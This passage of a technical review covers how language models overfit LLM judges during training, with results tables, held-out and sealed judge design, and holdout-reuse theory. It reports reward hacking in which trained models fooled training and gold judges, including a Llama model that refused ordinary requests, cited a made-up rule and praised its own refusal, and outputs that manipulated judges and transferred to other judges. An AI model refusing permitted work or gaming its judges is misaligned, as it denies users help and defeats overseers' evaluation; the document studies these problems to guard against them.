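| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% | 31 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 33% to 21% | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% to 91% | 33% to 11% | 53 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% | 69 |
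| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% | 56 |

In the worst case, the judge accepted practically every answer from a model that got 2% of them right. The wrong answers it accepted showed no obvious sign of trickery. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 set up the problem incorrectly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Extra length doesn't explain the judge's errors either, because in 11 of the 12 pairs, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected.

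Across all 12 pairs, the judge's AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, so better judges tended to accept fewer wrong answers. The calculated 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14. The true interval is somewhat wider, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent even though they share judges and models.

A rival explanation is that the judge's lead over the model is what matters. Wang chose some judge-model pairs in advance to test this. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the bigger one, but the smaller judge's fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the rival explanation but doesn't refute it, because with only 12 pairs, the correlations for the judge's quality and for its lead were too imprecise to tell apart statistically.

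Wang's control runs used true correctness as the reward, which separates the judge's influence from that of the training method. The larger model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), and the smaller model gained 2.2 (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). A flat accuracy curve for the smaller model is therefore not evidence against its judge, since the model might not have improved under any reward. However, the smaller model was still at 32% after 150 steps in its control run, so the training method alone does not explain a collapse to 2%.

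Training looks more successful when measured by accuracy on the training samples, which rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. Under the Qwen2.5 7B judge, the small model's accuracy on these samples rose from 23% to a peak of 47%. Random sampling often misses a solution that a model finds when it answers greedily, and training made the samples more like the greedy answers. This accounted for most of the increase in the four rising pairs that Wang checked at step 50, and it also happened when the reward was true correctness. Sampling from the trained model does produce better answers, but the model has learned little new arithmetic.

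These results all come from one task and small models. The judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and only one of them was smaller than the model it judged. The percentages are a poor guide to how a frontier model would perform as a judge, although the order of the judges may well carry over.

### Prompt optimisation

Overfitting doesn't require training a model's weights, as the keyword boilerplate in Wahi's compliance reviews showed. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while precision stayed the same, which, taken literally, is a gap of 57 points. But the two scores measure different things, and the paper gives no figure for precision, which was measured against human reviewers' decisions. The two pass rates also probably come from different sets of cases, because in a suite of fewer than 20 cases, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% needs a number of cases divisible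 by five.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, report a gain that persisted under a different judge. Their optimiser, GEPA, has a language model read the full record of a run, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. They applied it to a research agent built on GPT-5.4 that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The score is zero for a wrong answer and otherwise depends mainly on whether the links work and whether two smaller OpenAI models find the cited sources relevant and supportive.

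On 500 tasks about topics new to the optimiser, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The same judges had guided the optimiser, so Lumer and colleagues regraded 12 of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. On those 12, the gain was 0.069 under the original judges and 0.129 under Claude, a gap of −0.060. One of the researchers also labelled a sample of citations without seeing the verdicts. Claude agreed with the labels on relevance 91% of the time, and the original judge 78%. Both agreed with the labels 80% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

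The spread of gains over the 500 tasks implies that an average over only 12 has a standard error of about 0.09, more than the whole gain under the original judges. The comparison between judges is probably more precise, because both graded the same tasks, but the paper gives no margin of error for it. The result is some evidence against a large gap in this run, but it is no evidence that the gain is really larger under Claude's grading.

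The reward is a likelier reason than run length for why one prompt optimiser gamed its judge and the other apparently didn't. The agent in Lumer and colleagues' study had to answer correctly and cite working links before the judges' opinions could earn it much, whereas keywords alone could satisfy the judge in the compliance reviews. Run length doesn't explain the difference because both searches were short. Wahi's runs lasted about five rounds, and GEPA's best prompt came from a search that produced only seven candidates.

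The GEPA study had a larger gap between two sets of tasks scored by the same judges. The winning prompt gained 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select it and 0.079 on 500 new ones. Reporting the first figure would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

### The gap in Elo points

None of these studies reports the gap in Elo points, and percentages from judges that mark answers one at a time cannot be converted to Elo afterwards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest. It plots the crowdworkers' Elo ratings of its final models beside predictions from the reward model's scores, and the predictions were much too high. A difference of one point in reward model score corresponds to 174 Elo points.

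The reward model had scored single replies to ready-made conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. This difference explained a significant part of the excess, and that part disappeared when the reward model graded the crowdworkers' conversations instead. The rest could reflect overfitting, checked here against people's judgment rather than a second model. The paper shows these results only as curves.

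### The cases side by side

| Case | Check | Under the training judge | Under the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Another judge (reward model) | Rises | Keeps up to about 150,000 samples, then lags |
| Gao and colleagues | Another judge (reward model) | Rises | Rises, peaks and falls |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine, 8B | Another judge | Rises to 72% | Peaks at 31.2%, then declines |
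| Yang and colleagues, science, 8B | Another judge | Rises | Falls 21.5 points from its peak |
| Wang, 0.5B model, Qwen2.5 7B judge | Answer key | +11 points | No change |
| Wang, 0.5B model, OLMo 2 1B judge | Answer key | +38 points | −31 points |
| Wahi, compliance reviews | Human labels | +57 points | No change, no figure given |
| Lumer and colleagues, research agent | Another judge | +0.069 | +0.129 |

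None of these runs optimised against a panel of judges. The rows checked by another judge deserve less trust than those checked against an answer key, because an optimiser can fool a gold judge too. Wang cites Liu and colleagues (2026), whose models did well under a gold judge partly by producing adversarial outputs.

### What seems to set the size

Judge quality is the best-supported explanation for the size of the gap. In Wang's table, the gap runs from 11 points under the most accurate judge to more than 50 under the three least accurate. In Gao and colleagues' curves, β shrinks steadily as the training judge grows. The amount of training data also matters, as Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But size is a poor guide to quality across model families. Among Wang's judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the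 fooled fraction settled at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

High initial accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge will stay reliable. Wang notes that Huang and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate mathematics verifiers could still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning. A judge can also become less accurate as the outputs improve. The final reward model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* picked the answer people preferred in 74% of comparisons between early systems' answers, but in only 67% of those between the latest systems' answers.

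The gap also grows with the length of the run, but there is no safe number of steps. The medical and science runs improved for 200 steps or more before the gold score began to fall. In the arithmetic runs, accuracy never clearly improved, and the fooled fraction passed 0.3 after 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pair. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for distance from the starting model did not help, because it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and left a larger gap.

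The shape of their curves has held up better than any particular stopping point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. Win rates according to GPT-4 also followed the reinforcement learning formula, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a different law that also accounts for how much preference data the training judge learned from. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and training judges with 0.6 to 4 billion.

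The size of the model being trained seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap, with the gold score peaking at almost the same KL divergence. In Yang and colleagues' runs without dropout, the smaller models had larger differences between judges, but those differences partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's leniency. The fall from the peak gold score to the average over steps 400 to 600 did not consistently rise or fall with model size. From the largest model to the smallest, it was 3.0, 4.7 and 3.5 points on medicine and 17.1, 21.6 and 15.9 on science. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a judge.

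The task had a much larger effect in the same figures. With the same judges, training method and starting model, the 8-billion-parameter model lost about a tenth of its peak score on medicine and a quarter on science. The two tasks differ in their questions, their rubrics and the level the gold score had reached, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the difference in losses. A gap measured on one task is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on another, even with the same set-up.

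## Choosing a held-out judge and keeping it unseen

The gap measured on one task predicts little about the gap on another, so each run needs its own held-out judge. This judge should make few mistakes, and they should differ from the training judge's. Its verdicts must not reach the optimiser at any point during the run, even indirectly, which can happen in several ways.

### What to look for

The held-out judge usually comes from another model family, because models from the same developer or base model tend to share errors. Yang and colleagues checked an OpenAI judge with one from Anthropic, and so did Lumer and colleagues. Using a different family reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

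The held-out judge should be at least as accurate as the training judge on the task in question. A weaker one misses faults that the training judge catches, and there is little reason to trust it when the two disagree. A strong judge costs less to hold out than to train against, because a held-out judge reads far fewer outputs. Comparing a checkpoint with frozen opponents on 500 prompts, in both orders, takes 1,000 calls, so 30 checkpoints take 30,000. A reinforcement learning run with 64 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt uses more than that in its first 30 steps. If only one strong judge is available, there is also a case for training with it, because a more accurate training judge leaves the optimiser less to exploit. The difference in cost is usually enough reason to hold it out instead.

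A judge's errors also depend on how the developer asks for the verdict. Nair and colleagues replaced DEEVO's three-round debate with a single call to the same model, and the winning prompts' accuracy on customer-service tasks fell from 83.7% to 74.1%. A held-out judge with its own instructions and format can therefore avoid some of the training judge's errors. For example, if the training judge checks answers against a list of criteria, the held-out judge can compare whole answers without seeing the list. This change reversed the verdict in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

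Changing only the judge's format is a weak defence, because the model keeps its other biases. Changing both the model and the format makes a gap between the training and held-out judges' scores harder to explain. Having the training judge's model rate the same stored answers with the held-out judge's instructions can help separate the two causes. If most of the gap disappears, the system has mainly fitted the wording of the training instructions. If the gap remains, the system has probably fitted the training judge's model.

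### Accuracy on answers to the same prompt

Developers often vet a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels over a mixed set of answers. In Landesberg's main data, this correlation overstated how well the judge picked the best answer to a prompt. GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the labels, but it picked the best of four answers only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts. The last column shows the share of the possible gain over a random pick that each judge achieved.

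| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five judges did worse within prompts than overall, but ranking them by overall correlation gives the same order as ranking them by the gain they captured. Overall correlation may therefore be good enough for ranking candidate judges, though it doesn't show whether the best one is good. Accuracy also has to be measured for the exact version of a judge, since GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the gain here and GPT-5 captured 21% in the main data.

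Easy comparisons inflate the overall correlation. Landesberg's data include a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, and adding these raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. The most realistic test, a pilot with only 24 prompts, used several answers from a single model, as an optimiser does. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge's picks captured only 2.2% of the gain. Recalibrating the scores raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but left the captured gain almost unchanged.

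Landesberg points out that overall agreement can be the right measure for ranking whole systems, and ranking checkpoints is such a task. But a held-out judge ranks them by comparing two answers to one prompt at a time. Random mistakes in those comparisons even out over many prompts, though they make real differences harder to detect. On Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 favoured the better answer 60.5% of the time when it scored answers singly and 80.6% when it compared them directly, with ties counting as half. If such errors are equally likely whichever checkpoint gave the better answer, a true win rate of 80% appears as 56% with single scoring and 68% with direct comparison. Using more prompts does not remove mistakes that consistently favour one checkpoint's style.

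A good test of a prospective judge is a few hundred pairs of similar answers, labelled using ground truth or careful reading. Ideally, the answers come from the system itself, at different stages of an earlier run. With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of 6 percentage points.

### How a held-out judge stops being unseen

A judge left out of the reward can still influence it, for example through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on Claude's verdicts, optimises against it and checks the result with Claude. The gap between the two models' scores shows where the reward model copied Claude badly, but not the errors it inherited, since both judges make them. Gao and colleagues used this setup deliberately, but outside such an experiment the original judge's own errors matter too.

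The held-out judge may also have written the material that the system learned from. Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) used the term preference leakage for a judge's tendency to favour systems trained on text produced by the judge itself or a closely related model. Similarly, if the held-out model drafted the criteria that the training judge applies, training already optimises for the held-out model's criteria. One model can easily end up in several roles. In Zhang and colleagues' work on ArenaRL, Qwen3-Max helped to write the training questions, summarised long web pages for the research agent, judged the training matches and supplied half of the final verdicts.

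Information from a held-out judge probably reaches training most often through the developer. A developer who stops a run when the held-out rating peaks, chooses the checkpoint it favours or tunes a setting by it is in effect doing best-of-K selection by hand. Reading the judge's explanations can leak more than reading its ratings. MADE, the evolutionary system of Zhao and colleagues, passes its judge's written criticism to the model that revises the candidates. When that model received only the numerical score, the result on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30. A developer who reads a held-out judge's criticisms and then edits the training rubric supplies the same kind of feedback.

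### Traits that pass through scores

A judge can pass on its preferences through scores alone, even when the outputs it scores have no visible connection with them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, to write lists of invented syllables or of numbers. The judge was the same base model, given a preference for one animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning. The reward depended on the probability the judge assigned to each list. Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal, and after 80 steps Kim and Choi compared how strongly the two trained models favoured one animal's name over the other's.

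Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed a validity check, and 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal, including six in which the model had written only numbers. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative probability of the two names by about 7%, and the animals the models named rarely changed. The shift disappeared in the two combinations where they removed the part of the reward on which the twin judges differed.

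The effect seems to occur only when the judge and the trained model share a base model. When the judge was built on the other small model, none of the 46 valid combinations showed a reliable shift. Nor did any of 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, some of them from the trained model's own family. These judges' scores still depended on their favourite animal, but their preferences among the same lists had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of a judge built on the trained model. The tests could have missed small effects, though over all 46 combinations the shift was clearly larger with a same-model judge.

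It is therefore best to avoid using one base model as the system, the training judge and the held-out judge, because the system could acquire preferences that the held-out judge shares and that no reader would notice in the text. It is uncertain how far the result extends to ordinary judging, since the models were small and most judges rate quality, not the probability of a text. However, replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in two combinations, so the effect doesn't depend on finely graded rewards. It also isn't limited to harmless traits. Kim and Choi tested 12 further combinations with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six showed a reliable shift after 80 steps, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it.

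### Wear from repeated use

A held-out judge usually scores answers to a fixed set of prompts, and each time its scores influence a decision, its later scores become less trustworthy. The theory comes from research on held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that choosing each new analysis based on earlier results, known as adaptive reuse, can easily overfit the held-out data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study the same problem in machine learning contests, where entrants submit answers, see their score on a public leaderboard and try again.

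Let n be the number of prompts and k the number of looks, with scores between 0 and 1. If the developer fixes all k systems before the first look, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 500 prompts and 95% confidence, ε is 6.1 percentage points for one look and 9.1 for 100. The extra looks add little to ε because k, the number of looks, appears only inside a logarithm.

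Adaptive looks, where earlier scores influence later entries, can produce much larger errors. On an ordinary leaderboard the possible error grows with the square root of the number of looks, k, and an entrant who knows none of the answers can exploit this. Suppose the contest has 500 yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits 100 random answer sheets, reverses every sheet that scored below half, and then answers each question by majority vote over the sheets. After the reversals, each sheet tends to be right slightly more often than wrong on these questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final entry scores about 64% on these questions and 50% on new ones.

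Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant doesn't see small gains due to luck. Blum and Hardt compare its guarantees with those in an earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). The table shows how the largest error grows, ignoring constant factors.

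| Procedure | Growth of the error |
|---|---|
| All systems fixed before the first look | √(log k / n) |
| Ordinary leaderboard, adaptive entries | √(k / n) |
| Fast general method of 2014 | k^(1/5) × (log k)^(3/5) / n^(2/5) |
| 2014 method for at most r rounds of adaptation | √(r × log k / n) |
| The Ladder | (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) |

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error than the one in the first row, even when all the systems are fixed in advance.

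These guarantees cover the worst case, and the constants are large. With 100 looks and a 5-point margin, the Ladder's formula requires about 40,000 prompts to keep the error within 10 points at 95% confidence. Ordinary use may cause much less overfitting. Blum and Hardt rescored the entries to a contest on the competition site Kaggle and found little overfitting. The ordinary leaderboard's errors were mostly no larger than chance would produce.

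The bound with r is the most useful one for a training run. Saving the checkpoints and rating them all after the run counts as one round, however many there are. Rating them during the run and changing the settings in response adds a round each time. Limiting the feedback also helps, and Dwork and colleagues derive guarantees from how briefly that feedback can be described. If a developer asks ten times whether the gap has passed a threshold and learns nothing else, the ten yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 1,024 different final systems. Substituting 1,024 for k in the formula above gives an error of at most 10.3 points with 500 prompts.

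Fresh prompts remove only part of the bias that comes from using a held-out judge to pick a checkpoint. Suppose a run ends with 30 checkpoints whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 Elo points. The judge's persistent bias toward certain styles adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and using only 500 prompts adds another of about 16. If all three are independent and normally distributed, the top-rated checkpoint will appear about 56 points better than average. About 30 of those points come from quality, 18 from chance in the choice of prompts and 8 from the judge's style bias. Rating the winner again on 500 new prompts removes the 18 points on average, but the 8 points remain because the judge has the same bias on the new prompts. None of the bounds covers this bias, since the theory treats a system's average score over unlimited new items as the truth, and here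 that average still includes the bias.

### Many private variants, one pool of voters

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, shows how this can happen when the judges are people. Visitors enter a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and vote, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these matches and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

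In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten variants raised the score by about 100 points. Luck in the voting would explain little of that gain. The best of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, but a rating from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6. Most of the gain would have to come from variants that voters really prefer, so collecting new votes wouldn't remove it. Whether it counts as overfitting depends on how well the voters' preferences match quality.

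The site's organisers replied that they publish only the score of the model that a company releases. This stops a company from advertising a withdrawn variant's score, but the company may still have chosen the released model because it scored best with the same voters in private testing. Testing also gives companies data to train on. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

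The Ladder would offer less protection here, because it compares each entry only with that entrant's previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. If each private variant works like a separate account, 27 variants need about 27 times as many items. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those for private variants, and limiting each company to perhaps three variants at a time. They disclose a stake in the matter, as several of them have submitted models to the leaderboard and they launched private variants of their own for the study. A developer can apply the same rules within a single run by logging every use of the held-out judge and reporting how many candidates it rated.

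### A judge for steering and a judge for the report

Once a developer uses a judge to make decisions about a training run, that judge is no longer unseen, so a run needs two judges outside the reward. The developer can use the first, the held-out judge, to track the gap between its ratings and the reward judge's, decide when to stop the run and choose a checkpoint. These decisions will make its ratings somewhat too favourable. The second, the sealed judge, rates the starting checkpoint and the chosen one once, after all the choices are final, and the developer reports its result.

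Kaggle's contests already divide test items this way, using one part for the public leaderboard and the other to rank entries after the contest closes. With language-model judges, the second part needs a new judge as well as new prompts.

The sealed judge works only if the developer commits to it in advance. Before the run, the developer should write down the judge's exact version and instructions, the prompts and opponents, and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint. Trying five sealed judges and reporting only the most favourable would recreate the problem of private variants. If a disappointing result leads the developer to resume training, the judge has influenced the run, and the developer needs a new sealed judge for the next report.

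The final reading should also use more prompts than the steering judge's. With 500 prompts, the gain between two checkpoints has a 95% margin of error of about 43 Elo points, which is too wide to detect the 26 points of luck and taste in the example with 30 checkpoints. With 2,000 prompts, the margin falls to about 22 points, and the reading takes 8,000 calls in all.

Suitable judges may be scarce, since the training judge, the held-out judge and the sealed judge should ideally come from three model families, none of them the system's own. If only one judge is available besides the training judge, someone who mainly wants a good system should use it to guide development, and someone who has to convince others should keep it sealed until the run is over. Sealing prevents leakage and stops the judge from becoming less useful through repeated use during the run, but it doesn't make the judge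 reliable. Optimisation has produced outputs that even judges with no part in it scored too highly.

### Who judged the published results

Four published optimisers that use Elo ratings, tournaments or evolution with a language-model judge show how far practice is from this arrangement.

| Optimiser and task | Judge during optimisation | Judge of the reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DEEVO, customer service and navigation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | Answer key |
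| DEEVO, writing, role play and humanities | The same model that wrote the answers (Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3 70B) | A language model, with no separate model named |
| ArenaRL, travel planning and research | Qwen3-Max | Average of Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet |
| MADE, reasoning and charts | GPT-4o | The same judge, GPT-4o |
| MADE, software development | GPT-4o | Share of requirements met and tasks solved, with no evaluator named |
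| AutoSG, optimisation programs | Apparently Claude Opus 4.6, the only model listed | Running the programs |

None of the four papers reports a separate result from a judge that played no part in the optimisation. *AutoSG* doesn't need one, because it can check its programs against ground truth by running them. The three programs it chose over three independent runs took the top three places in average rank on each of two standard sets of test functions.

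ArenaRL comes closest to using a held-out judge, but it averages Claude's verdicts with Qwen3-Max's. On travel planning, the average win rate rose from 16.4% before reinforcement learning to 41.8% after it. A gain of 50.8 points under Qwen3-Max and none under Claude would produce the same average. The final test also used pairwise comparisons of the whole working process, as the training had, while the rival methods trained on single scores for the answer alone. As evidence against overfitting, Zhang and colleagues report that the language models' verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time. That overall figure doesn't show whether the disagreements favoured the trained system. The research tasks provide better evidence, because the share of attempts that produced a valid answer rose from 32% to 99%, and this can be measured without a judge's opinion.

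MADE's scores on reasoning and charts are the hardest to interpret, because GPT-4o both selected the outputs and graded them, while the outputs they were compared with had not been selected this way. On reasoning the average grade rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, and on charts from 46.20 to 59.85 out of 100. When Zhao and colleagues added noise to the same charts and had GPT-4o grade them repeatedly, its agreement with itself was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for the higher grades, but a lasting preference in the judge would produce the same consistency. On software development, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9% over three rounds of evolution, while the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. That fall matches a change from two tasks to one out of 55, which is too few to confirm the improvement or cast doubt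 on it.

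## When the held-out judge is fooled too

Even a sealed judge can share a weakness with the training judge. If the optimiser exploits that weakness, both ratings rise while quality stays the same, and the run looks like a success. In the earlier notation, where a score contains quality q and error e, two equally sensitive judges give

rating gap = change in the training judge's e − change in the held-out judge's e

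The change in q cancels out of the gap between the two judges' scores, and so does any error the judges share. A gap near zero can therefore mean that the system improved or that it fooled both judges equally, and there is a proof that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence for the same reason. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to decide whether agents had cheated. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a small blind check, each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases. The judges agreed in 23 of those cases, but both differed from the human label in five of them. The check targeted difficult cases, so it doesn't measure overall accuracy, but comparing the two judges would not have flagged any of those five.

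### A gold judge that rewarded refusals

The most detailed example is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of these scores were used to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

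The small non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The small reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

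With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most of the models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising distance from the starting model, at four strengths with the largest judge, but this didn't prevent it either. A held-out judge would have revealed the overfitting in all these runs.

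Models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges again scored near the maximum under their own judge, but their gold scores rose too. The gold scores climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The two curves showed no sign of overfitting.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 of the outputs and found that the Llama model had stopped doing what the prompts asked. It consistently refused ordinary requests, cited a rule it had made up to forbid them, and added text praising its own refusal.

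Warnings in the judge's instructions didn't help. Early trials had produced outputs written to manipulate the judge, so the instructions said to treat any such output as very poor. Liu and colleagues also added rules against this strategy, but the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, still missed it, even though OpenAI had trained the model to resist instructions planted in its input.

### What the training judges had inherited

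The models never received the gold judge's verdicts during training, so in that sense it was held out. But the training judges had learned from it, and what they learned made a difference. The table compares six of the small judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Learned from the gold judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Models' final gold scores |
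|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning | Scores and written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge doesn't predict whether models trained with it will fool the gold judge. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced models that fooled the gold judge. The most likely explanation is that a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its weaknesses.

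But copying the reasoning wasn't enough by itself. Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on much shorter reasoning from the gold judge, averaging 43 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 982. Models trained against this judge showed more hacking when the gold judge scored them. Gold scores also declined for models trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge. A second explanation may therefore be partly right. On this explanation, a careful judge rejects the easy tricks, and the ones that get past it are more likely to work on other capable judges.

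A held-out judge is a poor check on a training judge that learned from the held-out judge's reasoning. It is a better check on one that learned from its scores, since the gold judge exposed the hacking in those runs.

### Transfer to judges outside the experiment

The deceptive outputs also fooled a judge that had no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 picks the better of two answers, one from the model being tested and one from a baseline model. The prompts differ from those in training, where the judge scored one answer at a time. On the 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, equivalent to a lead of about 374 Elo points. Of the 28 other models listed, only OpenAI's o3 did better, with 92.4%.

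The same model scored 39.1% on the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the benchmark's two parts. It used similar tricks and also inserted extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark the other answer down.

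OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so this experiment shows transfer only between one developer's models. The trick also does not always emerge. Liu and colleagues report that the models they trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did worse on the benchmark.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found transfer between models from different developers, using school arithmetic problems with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training made it more likely to give answers it accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Four judges not used in training then assessed the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of three runs.

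| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 |

The larger Qwen judges were almost as vulnerable as the training judge. The rise was smaller for the other two families, but even Llama's was about a third of the training judge's. A judge from another family would therefore have shown a gap here, but its results would also have indicated progress that hadn't happened.

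The inflation also transferred in the opposite direction, from a Gemma judge to a Qwen judge. When Zhou used Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation. A Qwen judge then reassessed the answers from two of those runs, and the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen from 35% to 62% in one run and 64% in the other.

Wang's results suggest that transfer depends on the training judge. He showed Llama 3.2 3B wrong answers that had fooled his Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, had little effect on Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. Answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges gave fractions of 0.07 to 0.36, although some of those used for the 7-billion-parameter judge were correct answers that the program had misread as wrong. Wang tested the answers on only one judge, but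 the pattern fits the second explanation for Liu and colleagues' result.

Zhou also derives a limit on how far any judge's pass rate can exceed the truth. If a is the share of correct answers, the judge passes some of the a correct ones and some of the 1 − a wrong ones, so

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers passed − a × share of correct answers failed

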